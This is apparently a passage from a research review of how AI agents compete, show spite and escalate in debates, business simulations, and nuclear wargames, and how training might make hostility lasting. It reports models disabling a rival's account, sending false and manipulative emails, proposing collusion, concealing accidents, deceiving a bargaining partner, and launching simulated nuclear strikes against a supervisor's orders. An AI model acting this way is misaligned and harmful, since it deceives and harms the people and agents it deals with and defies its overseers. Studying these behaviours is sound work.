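The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They worked on three kinds of task: finding a hard-to-locate fact, answering an open research question and writing a persuasive essay. Another model scored every contribution for puffery (exaggerating one's own merits), incendiary tone, aggressiveness towards opponents and flattery. Ma and colleagues combined these into a score for "over-competition". In some debates, a fair judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

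| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Survival rules | Survival rules with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Fact-finding: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions: factual score | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Essays: factual score | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

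The survival rules had by far the largest effect where there was no right answer. The agents' work also became less accurate, which is a problem even for an owner who doesn't mind rudeness.

A fair judge reduced over-competition in all three tasks but halved accuracy in the fact-finding one. Ma and colleagues think the judge made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses that a hard search needs. A biased judge, which praised some agents and criticised others regardless of what they wrote, made agents less aggressive but more prone to flattery.

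Models differed in how they competed. Claude Opus 4 had the most inflammatory tone of the four, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most. In a larger group of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive overall and ChatGPT-4o the least. GPT-5 ranked near the top for ability but was fairly restrained, so more capable models weren't always more combative.

These scores describe only the agents' language. The debates came closest to harmful action in a version where agents voted on which proposal was worst. Voting made the debates calmer overall, but as rounds passed and agents dropped out, the voters showed more signs of scapegoating, which here means marking down an opponent to save oneself.

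The animosity doesn't seem to have lasted. After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every agent in turn that it had won and that it had lost, and each time asked about its opponents. Claude Opus 4 chose to praise them about 95% of the time in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, criticising them about 60% of the time when told it had won. Kind answers on a questionnaire are easy to give, but these suggest that most of the models were acting out a role the rules gave them.

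The survival instructions combined several elements, including a single winner, a threat of removal and dramatic language. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tests similar elements separately, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B. Its agents chose posts to earn points, and the study tracked how often they picked a category, "Tier 5", that carried a risk of removal. Adding a calmly worded rule that agents could be eliminated raised the share from 29.6% to 38.8%. Aggressive wording added only 2 percentage points more, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The result suggests that toning down an owner's language wouldn't help much if the agent still faced elimination, although picking a risky post is not the same as attacking a rival.

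### Paying to hold a rival back

Giving up something to make a rival worse off is better evidence of spite than boasting. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) offered eight models such choices in *neuralFOMO*. Each model first picked one of four ways to assign points to itself and another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the other model had supposedly chosen.

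The table shows one set of options. The last column applies the earlier spite formula, where s is the spite weight.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Best choice when s is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | between 0.2 and 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | exactly 1, tied with B and D |
| D | −3 | −5 | above 1 |

In one conversation, Qwen3-30B began with A and switched to C after an aggressive move by its opponent, giving up 4 points to cut the rival's score by 8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe this as spite, and the model's stated aim was to improve its relative position. But B would have given it the same two-point lead and three more points. No fixed weight on lowering the rival's score makes C better than both B and D, so the switch looks more like a miscalculated attempt to get ahead, or like retaliation, than a stable preference for hurting the rival.

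Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, which left them with 1 point less and the other model with 5 less. This could reflect mild spite, but it could equally reflect a dislike of coming second or a sense that 4 and 2 is a reasonable split. Ramamoorthy and colleagues suspect that the ethical reasons these models gave concealed a competitive motive, yet they call Mistral Small 3.2 cooperative for reliably choosing the same option, and the choice alone doesn't show which description is right.

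Llama 4 Maverick's choices are stronger evidence of hostility. In a second set of options, it moved towards giving up its own points to take points away from its rival. Under the formula, those choices make sense only if s is at least two thirds. Grok-3-mini mostly went for its own points.

Even Llama's behaviour may not be spite, because the models believed they were being evaluated and the researchers told them who was leading. If the evaluation rewards whoever finishes ahead, lowering the rival's score is a way to win. Researchers could separate the two motives by telling models that only their own total counts and checking whether they still sacrifice some of it to lower the rival's.

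### Hostile words and harmful acts

How hostile an agent sounds does not always match how much harm it does. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also asked models to respond to statements from psychologists' envy questionnaires. When Gemini 2.0 Flash considered the idea that GPT-5-mini was more intelligent, it wrote, "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating." In the points game, though, the same model mostly adjusted its choices to the payoffs. By contrast, the agent that apologised before killing its neighbour did harm without sounding hostile.

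In the virtual town, fear for safety and resources made hateful language about 2.7 times as common but increased hostile acts by only 39%. An agent's stated bias towards its own group predicted more hostile acts in the next hour, while hateful language did not. If that holds elsewhere, a firm that monitors only for abusive messages could miss the agents most likely to do damage.

Even the town's data do not clearly separate words from acts. One of the researchers' examples of a hostile act is an agent that arrives late, interrupts a discussion and verbally attacks the other group. This is much milder than disabling a rival's account, which the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment did without any threatening instructions.

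The results depend heavily on the choice of model. Abdurahman and colleagues used only Mistral Small, a fairly permissive model, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 had suppressed hostility or refused to express it in early tests. Yet GPT-4o attacked more often than any other model on Masumori and Ikegami's grid. Training a model not to express hatred towards a group may do little to stop it from harming a rival when the situation looks like a practical problem.

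Chen's test of attacks by another group included GPT-6 Astra, but the attacks had no consistent effect on favouritism. The other experiments on threats and competition used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would respond. None of the experiments trained a model to compete, which could change it more lastingly than a prompt.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* covers some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a setting closer to ordinary business. Thirteen models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year at a time. They had instructions to make a profit but none to be ruthless, and a business that failed to pay its fees ten days in a row had to close. Of the 2,583 emails they sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to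 collude. Threats and manipulation together made up only about 2% of all emails.

Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email if the recipient had recently sent one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The odds were also 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, although this link weakened when other models classified the emails. Falling revenue had no clear effect, but the researchers could measure it for only 196 emails.

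About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false statements of fact, often about payments or deliveries that had never happened. There was almost no sign in the senders' recorded reasoning that they meant to deceive, and they often had not checked their own records before writing. A rival waiting for a payment could not easily tell such a mistake from a lie.

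## How do AI models behave when they act for rival states?

AI models that act for rival states in simulations usually escalate, and a few have gone as far as all-out nuclear war. Researchers became interested in how models behave in this role because armed forces were already trying out language models. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict.

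The models are more likely to advise than to decide. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an official in a hurry may follow a model's advice without thinking much about it.

### Eight nations and a neutral start

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight nations in each run. Every day, each agent recorded its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send unlimited messages.

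The researchers gave each action a score of −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence or 60 for a nuclear strike. The scale is lopsided, since a nation that balanced every act of posturing with one of de-escalation would still count as escalating. The table shows the average score per nation over ten runs. In two of the scenarios, one nation had attacked another before the simulation began.

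| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack | Nuclear share of actions, neutral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 7.08% |

Every model's average score was higher at the end than at the start in all three scenarios, though most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-3.5's score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons far more than the other models, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." It lacked the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

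All the models built up their nations' armed forces, even though disarming would have improved the nations' political stability. In one GPT-4 run that began with a cyberattack, seven of the eight nations strengthened their military or cyber forces on the first day. White strengthened both while announcing that it "believes in a world of peace, mutual respect, and cooperation". This looks like a security dilemma, in which the steps each state takes to protect itself make the others feel less safe, and it could lead to an attack. GPT-3.5, playing Red, launched a nuclear attack on Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons.

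These models are now very old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes similar results that Xu and colleagues obtained in 2025 with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Stronger reasoning did not remove the risk, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Asking the agents to think about de-escalation

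Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can reduce escalation with little effort. They reran the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed either its temperature, which controls how random its output is, or a few words of its instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
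| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the escalation score by only 8%. Asking the agents to write down their thoughts about de-escalation before acting worked much better, cutting violent acts by more than 80% and eliminating nuclear ones. The agents still escalated somewhat over the two weeks, reaching an average score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without this step.

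Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate quickly. But its starting score of 6.37 was well below those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the original study, so the test may not have been especially hard. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals.

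Another strategic problem is that all eight nations received the same calming instruction, whereas a real state can't edit its rival's prompts. It would want to know how an agent that shows restraint fares against one that doesn't, and a more recent experiment gives some idea.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In each game of Payne's simulation, two AI models each led a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

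On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. They moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to destroying the enemy's cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne also gave each one a number, such as 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a first limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

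Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| Model | Wins and losses, open-ended | Wins and losses, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
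| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

(The wins and losses leave out games between copies.)

GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model. It announced fairly mild actions and usually did what it announced, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, when little was at stake, but once the crisis grew more serious, it did more than it had announced in 60–70% of its actions.

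With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became as aggressive as the others. It used nuclear weapons in every deadline game, but in only 17% of its open-ended games. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited strike and won. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it much safer than it was.

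The deadline may be only part of the explanation, because the deadline games also used different stories. In one, the instructions included a warning that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, losing meant the end of the government and possibly the leader's execution. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A researcher could separate them by running each story with and without a deadline.

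### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model took an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing that action with a more extreme one. Only the model whose action was replaced received notice that it was an accident.

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the other side that an accident was unintended, but none did. Some hoped to benefit from the accidents. Gemini wrote that one "has likely convinced Beta that I am more risk-prone than I actually am", and planned to use that reputation to keep its gains.

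Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne regards as an error of hostile attribution. That may be a little harsh on Claude's opponents. In the middle of the scale, Claude exceeded its signal in 70% of actions, while accidents could affect at most 15%, so at least three quarters of the cases where it exceeded its signal were deliberate. GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals in only about 10% of actions. Accidents could explain a much larger share of those cases, so assuming they were deliberate would be a more serious mistake.

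Only Gemini started an all-out nuclear war on purpose. GPT-5.2 started two by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one case and several battlefield nuclear strikes in the other, and the simulation escalated both choices to all-out war.

### Good forecasts and bad decisions

The models differed in whether they expected the worst of each other. Gemini overestimated how far its opponent would escalate by an average of 55 points, the kind of error Jervis expected of states, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43 points. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

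Seeing a danger didn't always help a model avoid it. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, but the game ended in all-out war on that turn. Gemini therefore misjudged GPT-5.2's intentions less badly than the outcome suggests.

Claude sometimes de-escalated when it recognised that a conflict was spiralling. It did so against Gemini after reasoning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack. In a game between two copies of Claude, however, one described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose multiple nuclear strikes. It explained that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This idea came from the scenario, which included a warning to the established power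 that looking weak would embolden challengers everywhere.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. When models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. Their most accommodating move was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of actions.

Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation. A side that conceded would lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and the rules gave it little in return. The two sides could not sign a settlement that left both better off. A model trying to win had almost no reason to concede, although a human leader might still have offered a gesture to avoid a nuclear war.

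Threats didn't work well either. After a nuclear-level action (anything from an alert to a strike), the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### One answer or a whole crisis?

Models seem much more restrained when researchers ask them for a single decision. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to advise a real state by choosing from a list of options. Each model answered every version of each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten nuclear use in 8–22%, depending on the model.

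In Payne's simulation, by contrast, a nuclear weapon was used in 95% of games. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference.

Part of the gap comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. A model that looks safe on any single question may therefore be quite dangerous over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from facing an opponent that also escalates and from Payne's more alarming instructions.

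The name of the state also mattered. Jensen and colleagues used the same scenarios for different countries, and models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may reflect differences in the states' nuclear policies rather than prejudice. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, two agents built on the same model might behave quite differently just because one serves Pakistan and the other India.

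Models often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A rival trying to infer a state's intentions from such an agent's choices could easily mistake chance variation for a change of policy.

Language may also make a difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English. Jensen and colleagues report that the paper found some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

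The models in the benchmark, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than the ones Chen tested for favouritism, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models could be more cautious or better at winning.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a game with no states, leaders or weapons. In each round, copies of the same model chose between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ended as soon as any of them attacked. The outcomes were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the worst outcome for a model was to do nothing while the other attacked.

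Every game could last up to ten rounds, but in most versions the agents didn't know the limit. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each model and version, 320 in total. The table shows how many ended in war.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
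| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two agents, public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. In the last round, an agent has no future cooperation to protect, so it gains by attacking. An agent that expects an attack in round ten does better to attack in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Many of the models reasoned this way explicitly, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round. Claude Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game. GPT-5.2 changed in a similar way when Payne gave it a deadline.

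Some of the increase with three agents is expected, because one more agent might attack. If each agent had attacked as often as in the two-agent game, independently of the others, about 71% of games would have ended in war. The actual figure was 81.3%, so the third agent also seems to have made the others more likely to attack, especially with Claude Sonnet. GPT-5's explanation was that "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst".

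Chupilkin argues that messages let agents signal their intentions and build trust, and some agents tried to do this. One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a round in advance. But nearly all of the drop in wars came in the first round, before agents could read each other's messages. Wars broke out in the first round of 33 games with messages, compared with 51 without. Just knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made agents less likely to attack.

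### Little sign of gradual drift

In these games, war almost always began in the first round or not at all. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, and 28 of the 29 games that got past that round stayed peaceful to the end. In the version with messages, 46 of the 47 games that got past the first round stayed peaceful.

Most agents either attacked before they knew anything about the other side or found that peace worked and kept it. Peace broke down gradually more often when agents knew the game would end, but even then this was the exception. These results count against the idea that AI agents naturally drift from peace into hostility, at least in this setting.

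However, Chupilkin's game left out most of what could cause a gradual breakdown. It had no accidents or minor provocations, and it ended with the first attack, so nobody could retaliate. By contrast, two agents at a port may cancel each other's bookings for weeks and still keep dealing with each other. The results are therefore better evidence about whether agents strike first than about whether they get drawn into feuds.

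### Were the agents enemies from the start?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers made the agents rivals from the start. If so, the results show how an assigned rivalry escalates, but not how one arises between agents with nearly the same aims.

The objection is strong against Rivera and colleagues. Even in the neutral scenario, their instructions gave the nation Orange the goal of expanding its territory "by all available means", an aggression rating of 10 out of 10, and a strong distrust of three other nations. That may be why starting with an invasion made so little difference. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals.

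Payne's set-up was just as adversarial. One side was always the aggressor, territory was zero-sum, and each side's briefing described the other's leader in unflattering terms. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had models play out a dispute over Greenland, warns that its results for "Denmark" or "Russia" describe a model following a role prompt and are not evidence about the country itself.

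Chupilkin's agents are harder to dismiss in this way, because their instructions mentioned no enemies, history or grievances. But the payoffs gave them a strong incentive to attack.

But how far a rivalry escalates also depends on the model. In Payne's scenario about reassuring allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. In Chupilkin's basic game, GPT-5 nearly always ended up at war and Claude Sonnet never did.

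The objection also matters less for anyone worried about how states will use AI. As Rivera and colleagues point out, a real military would give its agents goals and a history too, and these would probably include a view of who the enemy is. Telling the agents in an experiment who their rivals are is therefore realistic. Anthropic's code-migration experiment is better evidence about how hostility could begin without such instructions, since nobody had told those agents that they had rivals.

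A more direct test could use the accidents from Payne's games. A researcher could describe the two states as friendly, name no aggressor, let both sides gain from a settlement, and randomly vary how often accidents happen. If games with more accidents still ended in more conflict, misread actions would be creating hostility, not just worsening it.

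## Could hostility become a lasting goal of an AI system?

In most of the experiments so far, any hostility ended with the run, because each new game began with fresh copies of the models that had no record of the previous war. Agents in everyday use carry more over from one day to the next. Hostility could persist in an agent's stored memory, or training could build it into the model's weights. An owner might also deliberately give an agent a hostile objective.

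Not all of these would be spite, because a note in a file usually records a belief or a rule rather than a preference.

### A grudge in the files

Suppose that after a bad week at the port, agent A writes in its notes, "B cancels our bookings on purpose, so lock it out early." The note will still be there next month. If A's firm switches to a newer model, that model will read the same note and could continue the hostility toward B.

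Agents can pick up lasting habits without retraining. In *PROVE* (2026), agents had to decide whether to accept work without evidence that it was sound. If the chance that the work was good was p, accepting it earned 10p points on average and rejecting it earned 10(1 − p). The base model's success rate was 87%, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. Through private reflections on earlier episodes, the agents gradually learned to accept work without evidence, which the paper treats as collusion.

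Those agents became too trusting rather than hostile. But an agent that reviews its own record could learn in a similar way to lock rivals out, if doing so repeatedly seemed to help.

Habits can also pass from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which new generations of agents could inherit the strategies of successful earlier ones. The agents played a repeated game that set individual gain against the good of the group. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time across the generations. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often fell below 60%. So inheritance doesn't necessarily make agents more selfish, and its effect depends a lot on the model.

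Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises Anthropic for leaving this kind of spread out of its overall risk assessment for its Mythos model. The author largely agrees with Anthropic that Mythos isn't yet good enough at secret long-term planning to spread misalignment without someone noticing quickly. But the author expects that spread during use will probably soon undermine Anthropic's case for safety unless its safeguards improve.

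A's firm could delete the note, but the hostility becomes harder to remove once other agents have copied the note, and harder still if the firm trains its next model on A's logs.

### Four ways training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might make an AI system spiteful.

Spite can work as a commitment. In the earlier contest over a single berth, an agent A with a spite weight above 0.8 pushes for the slot whatever its rival B does. If B knows this, its best reply is to give way, because its firm then gets 9 points instead of 5. A's firm gets 10 points, compared with the 9.5 it would average if both agents gave way. Training that rewarded A only for its own firm's points could therefore favour spite, even though nobody set out to reward harm. The advantage disappears if B is just as spiteful, because the two agents then jam the port and their firms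 get 5 points each.

Spite can also directly earn an agent a high score. If a developer keeps whichever agent does best in a group, an agent can win by improving its own result or by making everyone else's worse. This doesn't depend on what the other agents believe.

Hostility could also come from imitation, since models learn from human writing and human feedback, and people often retaliate even when it does them no good. Macé and colleagues cite a review of revenge research that found people base a punishment more on the offence than on what would prevent the next one. People even take revenge on strangers they will never meet again.

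Language models seem to have picked up some of this. In the task used in *Outraged AI* (2025), a participant sees how one player has divided 30 points with another. The participant can then wipe out the first player's earnings, but loses up to 9 of their own 10 points by doing so. The study found that language models put emotion ahead of this loss when enforcing fairness. This isn't necessarily spite, because punishing an unfair player may also uphold a useful norm. But a model that punishes almost regardless of its own losses would be dangerous in a dispute over a misread cancellation.

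Finally, a sensible habit may generalise badly. Suppose A and B learn in training that a single cancellation leads to a permanent lockout. The threat is so severe that neither agent ever cancels a booking, so the threat is never carried out and training does nothing to make it milder. When a software fault cancels a booking at the real port, the agents may respond with a permanent lockout. Macé and colleagues add that a model may find it simpler to learn a basic liking for punishment than to learn to calculate when punishment is useful.

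The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes a newer approach to this last problem. The Center's researchers study the "personas", or characters, that models take on, because a model that adopts a malicious persona in one setting might carry it into others.

### Why a contest for first place rewards harm

AI agents are shaped by training and also by developers and customers, who decide which models to keep, copy or abandon. Hammond and colleagues compare these decisions to natural selection. They suggest that competition could favour aggression, deception, vengefulness and spite towards outsiders, as it plausibly did in human evolution. This could happen, for example, if developers select agents for their performance relative to other agents.

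The lockout from the port example shows why. It cost A's firm 1 point and B's firm 4. An agent that cares only about its own firm's points has no reason to do this to a harmless rival. But suppose A's developer scores it on relative performance:

relative score = own payoff − average payoff of the rivals

If A has m rivals and locks out one of them, its own payoff falls by 1 and its rivals' average payoff falls by 4/m, so its relative score changes by 4/m − 1. With one rival, the lockout raises the score by 3 points, although A's firm is worse off. With four rivals the score doesn't change, and with ten it falls by 0.6. In effect, the developer has given A a spite weight of 1/m towards each rival, so the pressure to harm rivals is strongest when there are few of them.

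Evolutionary theorists reached a similar conclusion long before AI agents existed. The usual theory assumed an infinite population, in which harming one competitor doesn't change the average. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the theory to finite populations. It defines a strategy as stable if, when everyone else follows it, a single mutant using a different strategy can't do better than the average of the others. A mutant can beat that average by harming the others as well as by helping itself.

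Later researchers studied which preferences would survive, rather than which actions. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, altruism can be stable when each agent's activity benefits the other, and spite can be stable when it harms the other. A crowded port is closer to the second situation, because neither firm can use a slot the other has taken.

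The stability of spite may also depend on whether others can see an agent's preferences. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite was stable over a large range of conditions, but that only selfish preferences were stable when information was incomplete. That makes sense if spite benefits an agent by making others back down, since they won't back down from a preference they don't know about.

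Hidden spite can survive, though, when success is relative and the population is small. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, modelled two groups of n members fighting over a prize. Each member places a weight a on the payoffs of its own group and a spite weight s on those of the other group. The stable combinations, with neither weight below zero, satisfy

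a = 1/((2n − 1)(n − 1)) − ns/(n − 1)

For groups of two, this becomes a = 1/3 − 2s, so the spite weight s can range from 0 to 1/6. For groups of five, it can't exceed 1/45. Pure selfishness, with both weights at zero, is never stable.

Loyalty and spite are substitutes in this model, because either one makes a member fight harder for its group. The more a member cares about its own side, the less spite it needs. So even under strong competition between groups, ingroup favouritism doesn't have to come with hostility. The stable levels of both also shrink towards zero as the groups grow.

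How a developer compares versions of an agent also matters. In standard evolutionary models, selection favours players that maximise their own payoffs, which rules out spite. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) instead bases selection on local outcomes between pairs of players. A developer who pits two versions of an agent against each other and keeps the winner does something similar. But if the developer runs many games and keeps the version with the most total points, harming an opponent brings no advantage by itself.

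Many training methods use relative scores that don't create this problem. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for example, trains agents to protect their owners' interests in conversations with another language model. The model being trained writes several possible responses to the same prompt, and the method compares each response's reward, r, with the rest:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

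These responses are scored against each other, but one response can't sabotage another, so the comparison doesn't train the model to sabotage. Relative scoring becomes dangerous when the agents can affect each other's results.

This theory shows which preferences selection could favour, but not whether training a language model would produce them. Hammond and colleagues list the effect of rewarding relative performance among the largely unanswered questions.

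### What competitive training has done so far

The closest experiments trained models to win over an audience or to bargain. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated readers commented on both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

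"Gain" is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus 50%, in percentage points. The other columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as harmful, before and after training.

| Task and type of harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harmful | Llama: gain | Llama: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
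| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful messages became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. In the tenth case, Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The gains in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated readers to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

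The campaign statements are the most relevant to hostility between groups. Before training, one message praised a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without naming an enemy. After training, the message accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution. Nobody had told the model to blame an opponent, but the readers' choices rewarded it for doing so.

This falls short of hostility towards another AI agent. The competing messages came from the same model, and neither could interfere with the other. The results may therefore show how a model behaves when it tries to please an audience, rather than when it faces a rival. El and Zou also measured harm only in the tasks they had trained the models on.

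In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on three games in which agents affected each other and individual gain conflicted with the common good. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent rewarded for its own points, made the agents greedy in every game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, all the models started partly cooperative and drifted towards defection.

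In another game, two agents split a pile of coins that were worth 10 points each to one of them and 1 point each to the other. Their combined score was highest when every coin went to the agent that valued it more. Agents trained to maximize their own points tried to take everything and averaged 27.5 points a round against each other. Agents trained to maximize the pair's total averaged 49.9. When the two kinds met, the greedy agents got 50.6 points and the cooperative ones got 17.5, so the greedy agents scored only slightly more than cooperative agents did together, while their partners scored far less.

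Training against a fixed opponent also taught agents to deceive. After about 50 training steps, an agent based on a small Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. The game used rock, paper and scissors to decide which player valued the coins more. The agent sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this.

These agents were greedy but not necessarily spiteful, because taking coins from a partner also earned them points. Piche and colleagues didn't reward agents for outscoring their partners. Their work is better evidence that training can weaken cooperative habits than that it can give agents a goal of harming others. A different training method mostly prevented the greed.

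Habits like these might spread to other tasks. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task could lead it to give malicious advice on unrelated ones. If learning to deceive a bargaining partner has a similar effect, an agent trained to win negotiations might also become less honest or more aggressive at the port. Neither El and Zou nor Piche and colleagues tested for this.

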